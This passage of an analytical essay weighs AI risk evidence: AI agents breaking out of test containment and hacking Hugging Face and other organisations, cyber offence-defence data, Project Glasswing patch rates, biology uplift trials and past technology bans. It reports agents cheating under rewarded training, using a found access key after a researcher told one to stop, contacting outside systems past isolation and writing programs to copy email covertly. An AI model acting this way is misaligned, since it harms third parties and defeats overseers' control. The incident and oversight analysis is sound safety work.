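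They have a good deal of evidence on their side. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. In effect, the company had given very persistent agents problems they might be unable to solve and no good way to stop. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. People made these choices, and a regulator can require different ones. But the models' behaviour also matters, since hard test questions would not have led an ordinary program to break into another company.

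Liability after the fact is now being tested in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state is seeking a court order and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation each, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is very little for a company of that size. The court might count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would matter more than the fine.

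### Did OpenAI learn from it?

OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, paused some training, and now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Playtech.ro's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* summarises OpenAI's report of an incident soon after the new layers were added. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this in about 15 minutes and a researcher began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then added two separate blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent.

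California describes the delay less favourably, saying in its complaint that nothing stopped the run automatically and that human reviewers intervened only after another two hours. The two accounts may be consistent if the researcher started checking at once but took two hours to act.

This is a large improvement on July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests came 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and by September the delay had shrunk to hours. Advocates of precaution should count that as some evidence that companies can learn to contain their agents. But nearly all of the improvement was in noticing problems. A person still had to decide what to do, and an agent that can act within seconds can do a lot in two hours.

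### Other cases from 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The safety layer that failed was the test set-up, which Anthropic had misconfigured. Malicious software made by one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic made the disclosure nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack and more than three months after the first test. It later halted its outside hacking tests for several weeks. Two companies with separate staff and models had made similar mistakes within months, and Axios reports that Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing. Competition between developers doesn't guarantee diverse safeguards if they all test their models in much the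 same way.

Agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint lists Australian government websites among the targets of OpenAI's agents, alongside the Wikimedia Foundation and a public code library. The breach shows that isolation failed and that a test in one country can reach a public service in another. It provides little evidence about resilience, because without knowing when the breach was detected and what the agents saw, outsiders can't tell which layer stopped them or whether they stopped on their own.

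By 25 September, OpenAI had warned dozens of third parties about similar activity (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*). Many of the cases were probably minor. In some, agents left messages for each other on public wiki pages, which somebody then had to clean up. But OpenAI found the cases by reviewing its models' past activity, so some of the organisations may never have noticed the visits.

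In test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an AI agent's training failed to stop it from submitting malicious code to a shared piece of software. A human maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, rejected the code, so the runs did no damage through that route. Review by someone outside the test is a good example of an independent layer, because a flaw in the model doesn't affect the reviewer's judgment.

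Such reviewers may not cope as AI agents submit more malicious changes. In fully simulated tests with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, the Institute found that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out an unrequested attack through shared software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of malicious changes would miss one a year if agents submitted 20, and 1,000 if they submitted 20,000, even if the reviewer never got tired.

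In May, an OpenAI researcher told an agent working on a mathematical proof to stop trying to get another team's work. The agent agreed, then tried again with an access key it found on the computer. The researcher noticed before the automatic alert arrived, and OpenAI disabled the keys and temporarily withdrew the model, according to Playtech.ro. Close supervision worked here, but a company that runs thousands of agents can't assign a researcher to each.

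### Why small failures are a poor guide to large ones

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in November 2026 that the chance of an existential AI catastrophe was close to zero. His company suffered the worst of these attacks, so his confidence deserves some weight. But Exame points out that counting containment failures doesn't establish how likely a future catastrophe is.

Such a count is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there have been 80 incidents, each with the same unknown chance of becoming a catastrophe. If that chance were 3.7 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 80 became one. The record therefore makes a much higher risk unlikely, but it can't rule out a risk of 3 per cent per incident. Most of the 80 were probably too minor to become catastrophes at all, which would make the evidence even weaker, and the next incident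 may involve a more capable model.

The public also sees only some of the incidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had published 27 by the time of the lawsuit. No court has tested the claim, and it doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Even for the Hugging Face attack, the logs missed part of the activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by three people who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Air crash investigations, by comparison, usually take a year or more and don't need the airline's permission.

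Even with better reporting, the record of AI incidents would be biased, because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. People in any surviving world would look back on a series of failures that society had withstood, whether the danger had been tiny or large.

The Hugging Face attack was also survivable for reasons that might not hold next time. The agents were looking for answers to a test, so they had no reason to destroy anything. The company they attacked had skilled security staff, and everything it needed for the repair, from electricity to outside experts, remained available. A large enough failure could cut those off too, just as a tsunami can flood both a power station and its backup generators. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects losses of control to spread beyond computer networks, for example to financial markets (Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss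 of control'*). There, a fast chain of automatic trades could do harm that no technician can reverse.

In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, because OpenAI has disclosed further incidents since then. On 18 November it reported that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. A warning like this does little harm, but it is useful only if someone finds out why the agent wrote the programs.

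For that purpose, the number of layers left is a more useful measure than the damage done. The United Airlines crew that missed the mountain in 1974 did no damage, but almost nothing was left to prevent a crash. In the Hugging Face case, all of OpenAI's containment had failed and only the victim's own alarm remained. Counting the remaining layers requires detailed records, and METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Aviation has had systematic logging and independent investigations for decades, and the law requires both.

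## Are defenders gaining more from AI than attackers?

Optimists expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, and their case against restricting it depends heavily on this. The comparison matters because a company can recover from every break-in and still become less secure if attackers improve faster than it does. Computer security is the best place to test the optimists' expectation, because researchers there count the flaws they find, the fixes they release and the attacks they see. Researchers have much less data in biology, although a biological attack could do far more harm.

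### When both sides get better tools

Military scholars often express the offence-defence balance, the ease of attack compared with defence, as a ratio of costs. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours the neighbour.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of "offense-defense balance", including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, AI might make break-ins more common but help victims recover so quickly that total damage falls. The paper concludes that an overall judgment about which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to shift the balance towards defence in any case. But a government that wants to do this still has to know which way AI is shifting it.

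The balance can also change simply because both sides invest more, as Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because invaders can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection.

They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. Each side finds a random selection, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can use is:

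*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find 10, the attacker has about nine that the defender missed. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker has about 25. If each side finds 90, the attacker has about nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. The same improvement on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

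They argue more plainly in War on the Rocks that the defender will eventually discover every flaw. That will happen only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, but it also speeds up the addition of new ones because companies are installing a lot of new AI software. Google's security researchers tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

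The formula also assumes that defenders fix what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If, before an attack, defenders fix only a share *p* of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with *A* × (1 − *pD*/*N*) usable flaws. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

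| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all of them | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find, attackers never become worse off as both sides' tools improve. AI that only finds flaws could therefore help attackers indefinitely, but it would help defenders if they could keep up with the repairs.

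Defenders also do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because each repair is then more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used. In 2005 the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that such overlap was rare, so searching for flaws did little to stop attackers. Overlap may be more common now. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has several times seen an AI tool find a flaw that a different researcher then found independently (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)). The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, which is sensible because an attacker with similar tools is more likely to find any flaw that stays open.

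### Project Glasswing

AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than the steps that follow. Someone still has to verify that a flaw is real and disclose it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a fix. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the fix.

The largest public test of this is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

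Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows how far work on the serious flaws had progressed by 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos flagged | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| People confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
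| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them, and just over 1 per cent of all those Mythos had flagged.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Software companies usually allow 90 days before they make a flaw public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure may be too low if it leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

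Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Anthropic model. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available, so some of the benefit didn't require a secret model.

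These figures are encouraging, but neither comes with a count of the flaws the companies found but didn't fix. The 2,100 also aren't limited to serious flaws, so they can't be compared directly with the 75, though the difference is still too large to ignore. Mozilla can tell its own engineers to drop other work and can send the fixes to Firefox users automatically, while a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings may have no help.

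Oracle also patched more flaws, fixing 1,449 in its July 2026 update compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, found a 563 per cent increase in the number disclosed in Google's Chrome browser and suspects that AI tools caused it. Such a rise can be good news, because software makers usually provide a fix when they disclose a flaw in their own product.

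### How many flaws has Glasswing fixed?

In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures.

The 0.8 per cent figure reflects limited disclosure more than limited repair. Only 2,736 of the findings had reached the ledger, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Of the roughly 2,300 flaws the ledger listed as reported or fixed, about 9 per cent had been fixed.

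Disclosure then sped up, but repairs did not. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the numbers for 2 November:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| In the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported, not yet fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic had reported thousands more flaws to maintainers, but the ledger listed only 15 more fixes, so the share of reported flaws that were fixed fell from about 9 per cent to about 4. Many of these reports were recent, so the share may recover. If it doesn't, the software belongs in the part of the first table where better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker.

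The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws is almost certainly too low. Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count and close to the dashboard's earlier figure of 421. Not every entry proves that someone released a fix, but most published flaws have one. Even if all 442 were fixed, they would be only 1.2 per cent of the findings.

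Both companies have a commercial interest in this dispute. Anthropic sells the models and the scanning tool. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws customers should worry about, and customers have more reason to buy it if they believe that most AI-found flaws don't matter. Garrity accepts that AI is valuable for finding flaws, but he says the results don't match Anthropic's description of them.

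His case on severity is strong. Of the flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The count of 6,202 serious flaws in Anthropic's May update therefore looks too high, though Anthropic's own reviewers had already lowered many of the ratings.

Checking possible flaws takes so much time that Anthropic has begun to pass the work on to software maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its reviewers had examined only about 6,000. Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request and check findings themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings.

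Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Curl is unusually well examined, so other projects may have more real flaws left to find. But each false report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a repair.

AI can also write patches, which may matter more than its ability to find flaws. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). This could save days or weeks, but a bad patch could also cause failures, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

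### The race to install a patch

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Until then it may make the computer less safe, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the altered lines usually point to the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that AI is well suited to this work because a patch narrows the search to a few changes, whereas searching a whole program for an unknown flaw means reading a huge amount of code.

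A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it, and an n-day is one that already has a public fix. Google's researchers attribute the growth in attacks during 2026 to the rapid use of serious flaws rather than "a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They suggest that attackers may be using AI to analyse patches.

A defender's discovery can help attackers. For example, an AI research agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, which left customers little time to act, and five more groups were using it within a week. Without the agent, though, an attacker might have found the flaw first.

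Most organisations take much longer than that. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Suppose a company installs a patch after 90 days and attackers need four days to learn how to use the flaw, leaving the company exposed for 86 days. If AI cut the attackers' four days to zero, the exposure would rise to 90 days, whereas using AI to halve the company's patching time would reduce it to 41.

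More speed would help defenders a great deal but attackers only a little, because attackers are already very fast. This supports the optimists' hopes for AI, but only if AI speeds up the slow parts of patching, such as testing a patch on old hospital software and restarting machines that people are using. Attackers can also benefit in other ways. For example, an attacker who used to have time to exploit two flaws a month might now exploit 20.

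Faster patching doesn't help when the attack comes before the patch. Attackers are known to have started exploiting 884 flaws in 2025, nearly a third of them on or before the day the flaw was publicly disclosed, up from about a quarter the year before. In a more recent case, suspected Chinese spies used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' servers, for more than two months before a fix existed. Customers had to rely on other defences, such as keeping vCenter off the public internet and watching for unusual activity.

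Some equipment never gets a patch. In November 2026, the security company SonicWall told customers to replace one older generation of its firewalls immediately. Many internet-connected devices, such as sensors, stay in use for up to 20 years. The staff of a small town's water plant may not know that the plant has such equipment.

### Are attackers doing more damage?

The best long data series comes from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the year's flaws.

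That tiny share is weak evidence of safety, because disclosing another 50,000 harmless flaws would lower it without making anyone safer. The number of exploited flaws is a more useful measure, and it rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). By August 2026, attackers had used 141 flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

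Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August alone. Google's researchers warn that such small numbers can jump because of one busy group of attackers or when a company releases its patches (ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026)). A single month is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

VulnCheck's figures show a smaller rise. It logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 12 per cent more than 442, half its total for 2025. Google's data show a rise of about 70 per cent, but the two companies watch different networks and count differently, and Google's figures include July and August. VulnCheck concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". Only two of the 442 catalogue entries that Garrity traced to Anthropic had been used in attacks.

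But a lack of attacks on those flaws could mean that Glasswing is working, since attackers have less reason to use a flaw that defenders have already found and fixed. The figure could be low because Glasswing found mostly unimportant flaws or because it removed important ones in time. Nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

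AI-found flaws do seem to be more serious than others. In Google's data, half of those that researchers probably found with AI would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important software. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,500 serious flaws from notable organisations in June. In a later update, Epoch AI put the record before Mythos at roughly 490, and noted that the increase may be partly because more people are looking for flaws.

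None of these counts measures harm. In November, for example, an attacker used one flaw in Optimizely's web-testing service to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. That flaw adds one to a count of exploited flaws, the same as a flaw used to attack a single shop.

Defenders would be winning if the total damage from attacks fell while people kept using computers at least as much as before. Insurance claims, ransom payments and the hours that hospitals lose to attacks would be good measures, though victims often don't report attacks and the figures arrive late. An earlier sign would be most organisations installing patches before attackers can use the flaws. It would also be encouraging if the number of exploited flaws fell even as AI tools became cheaper for everyone. So far, the number of exploited flaws is rising and patching remains slow. Garfinkel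 and Dafoe's model predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders later, so the optimists could still be right about the long run, but a government can't count on reaching the later stage.

### What has happened since September?

Google reported in November that it had for the first time found attackers using AI to discover flaws and exploit them without human involvement. The evidence came from a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the software on it, called exploit_agent, compared popular web applications before and after a security fix, wrote an attack and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims.

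Eight months earlier, Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, had written that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". A label on the server described the system as a pilot, and Google didn't say how many of its attacks succeeded. One case can't show how common such systems are, but it shows that exploiting a flaw after finding it no longer always requires a skilled person. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and fuzzers, which are older programs for finding flaws.

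There are other tools like Exploit_agent. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a free program built for security testing, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments since at least August. Google found that such tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. It expects them to become stealthier. Google also sells AI defences, and its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) advertises them on the same page where it announces the threat.

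AI can also waste defenders' time. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attack programs then appeared online. They didn't work, but security researchers had to check each one. Stenberg has much the same problem with false reports.

The figures on patches look better for defenders. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Attackers were reportedly using only one of the nearly 1,100 flaws it fixed in November. Researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws during the year, but only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. An organisation that can't install every fix can start with those 200. The government sometimes gives its own agencies three days to fix a flaw on the list.

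These attacks also make it harder to tell whom a restriction would stop. Exploit_agent was connected to several frontier models as well as models running on its operator's own computers. Other criminals break into companies' accounts and use the AI services the victims pay for, sometimes running up charges of $100,000 in a day. Blocking suspicious customers would stop some attackers, but not those who use someone else's account or an open-weight model.

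### Does the lesson from software carry over to biology?

Software defenders can remove a weakness, often within days. They can't do the same for the human immune system, so people can only add protection from outside, and a new vaccine takes months to make. In the formula above, *p* is low for biology because defenders can't quickly repair most of the weaknesses they know about.

A better AI model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. This fits the suggestion in the *International AI Safety Report* that biology already favours attackers.

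Openness also helps defenders more in some fields than in others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, keeps the locations of its landmines secret because it has little to learn about them from outsiders. In biology, publishing the genome of a new virus helps vaccine makers everywhere, but publishing a way around a safeguard mainly helps attackers if there is no fix.

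A biological attack takes physical work, which requires equipment, materials and practical skill. This gives defenders one advantage they don't have in software. AI would reduce that advantage if it could teach the skill to people who lack it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks. About half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

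The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. It also shows why written tests can mislead, because a model that answers biology questions very well may still be of little help to a beginner whose experiment keeps failing. But with so few successes, the trial can't rule out a smaller effect. A trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though again the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

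The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. The result also does not apply to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might use AI for different problems. Advocates of precaution can fairly say that the trial tested the least dangerous kind of attacker. Optimists can reply that novices far outnumber experts, and that Bostrom's worry about easy mass destruction depends on novices being capable of it.

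Another safeguard is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Screening works less well if AI can redesign a harmful protein so that it no longer resembles the known ones but might still function.

Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern on computers and found that existing screening software missed many of the new versions (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an upgrade, after which the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

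This is the closest biology has come to a software patch. Researchers found a weakness and told the right people, who repaired most of it before it became widely known. They could repair it because it was in a computer program rather than in the human body. But the upgrade works only at companies that install it, and many countries don't require companies to screen orders at all.

The researchers also withheld some of their data from the public and set up a review for scientists who want to see it. Such secrecy would be harder to justify for most software flaws, because thousands of maintainers and millions of users have to know what to repair, whereas the screening upgrade needed only a few specialists. Limiting access to the riskiest biological AI tools would therefore probably hinder defenders less than limiting access to AI that finds software flaws, although it would somewhat hinder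 medical researchers who design new drugs with similar tools.

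## What have bans and strict rules on other technologies done?

Governments and scientists have restricted many other technologies, and some of those restrictions are old enough to judge. The table compares seven of them.

| What they restricted | Did it hold? | Harm avoided | Harm caused | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Japan, from 2011 | Almost fully until 2015 | Perhaps another accident | Probably thousands of deaths from cold and heat | Fossil fuels, at a higher price |
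| US exports of strong encryption, until 2000 | Poorly | Unknown | Weak security for years afterwards | Copied and foreign software |
| Use of personal data in the EU, from 2018 | Mostly | Some loss of privacy | Fewer new apps, but the number is disputed | Apps that collect less data |
| Gases that destroy ozone, from 1987 | Very well | Millions of deaths from skin cancer | Modest costs | Yes, within a few years |
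| Unproven drugs in the US, from 1938 and more strictly from 1962 | Well | Probably thousands of birth defects | Fewer and later new drugs | Older drugs |
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974–75 | Yes, in open research | Unknown, perhaps none | A delay of months | Safer experiments |
| US funding to make certain viruses more dangerous, 2014–17 | Partly | Unknown | Delayed research | Safer methods, for some questions |

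### Japan's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. By May 2012, Japan had stopped all its other reactors. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, which cost more.

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but by 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had hardly used it. The study uses such differences to compare 21 large cities, month by month, from 2007 to 2014, adjusting for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for events that affected the whole country.

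In the study, a 10 per cent rise in electricity prices reduced household use by about 3 per cent, with a delay of one or two months because people learn the price from their bills. Most homes in these Japanese cities use electricity for heating. Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 per cent, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C, and a 10 per cent price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to that. Prices had no clear effect on deaths in milder weather, as one would expect if cold homes caused the extra deaths.

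In the latest version of the paper, revised in December 2022, the economists attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. Because the cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, the economists estimate over 4,500 deaths nationwide.

The abstract of the first version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), claimed that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The revised abstract omits this claim without explanation. The economists still make the comparison later in the paper, so they haven't retracted it, but it is one of their weaker results. They count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The total of 1,362 is higher than their estimate of 1,280 deaths from the shutdown in the cities. As they acknowledged in a brief for the Cato Institute, the shutdown comes out deadlier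 only if they extrapolate to the whole country.

That extrapolation assumes that winters in the rest of Japan are similar to those in the 21 cities and that people there respond to prices in the same way. One of the 21 cities is Sapporo, in a region with about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region, so a large share of the estimated deaths may come from that one city.

The number of deaths from the accident is also uncertain. By the end of 2025, officials had linked 2,350 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the after-effects of the disaster, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026). Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) gives a national total of 3,810. Both figures include deaths that had more to do with the earthquake and tsunami than with the reactors. If the estimate of 4,500 is right,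 the 2019 claim is probably right too.

But the claim doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents, not the one at Fukushima. With higher prices causing about 1,100 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima every year or two to save lives overall. Japan had had one such accident in more than 40 years of nuclear power. The shutdown looks like over-regulation, unless the next accident could have been far worse. In March 2011, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave.

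The shutdown may also have killed people in summer. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that government campaigns asking people to save electricity, partly by using less air conditioning, led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year. It also estimates that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. Some of those deaths might have happened without the shutdown, because the earthquake and tsunami had also damaged power stations. A slower shutdown would have given companies time to replace more of the lost power.

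Japan has since changed course. In 2025 the government dropped its aim of reducing its dependence on nuclear power, and by January 2026 companies had restarted 15 of the country's 33 reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Each restart requires a safety review. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric Power, which wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, had falsified data on earthquake resistance. Reviewing reactors one at a time can keep a badly run plant closed while other plants continue to supply electricity.

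### Encryption

For much of the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Officials feared it would help criminals and foreign governments hide their messages. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use this history as a warning against restricting AI.

In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

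American companies that obeyed US export controls on encryption sold weaker versions of their products abroad. In 1995, a French researcher decrypted one message from the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days, using spare computing time at his institute. After several court defeats, the US government lifted most of the controls in 2000. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

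Export controls on encryption continued to weaken security after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength encryption, because programmers had never removed it. One of the vulnerable websites belonged to the National Security Agency, the US spy agency that had wanted the controls.

American spies probably read some foreign messages more easily because of the controls on encryption, but the public can't tell how useful this was. The case is strong evidence against restricting software that one person can write and anyone can copy. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because training a frontier model takes a large company. Encryption also mostly protects people, so weakening it was almost certain to hurt defenders.

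### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to get people's consent for many uses of their personal data, and authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that over a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new releases fell by 47 per cent. The missing apps would have included popular ones, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell by almost the same proportion as new apps overall. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose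 about 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

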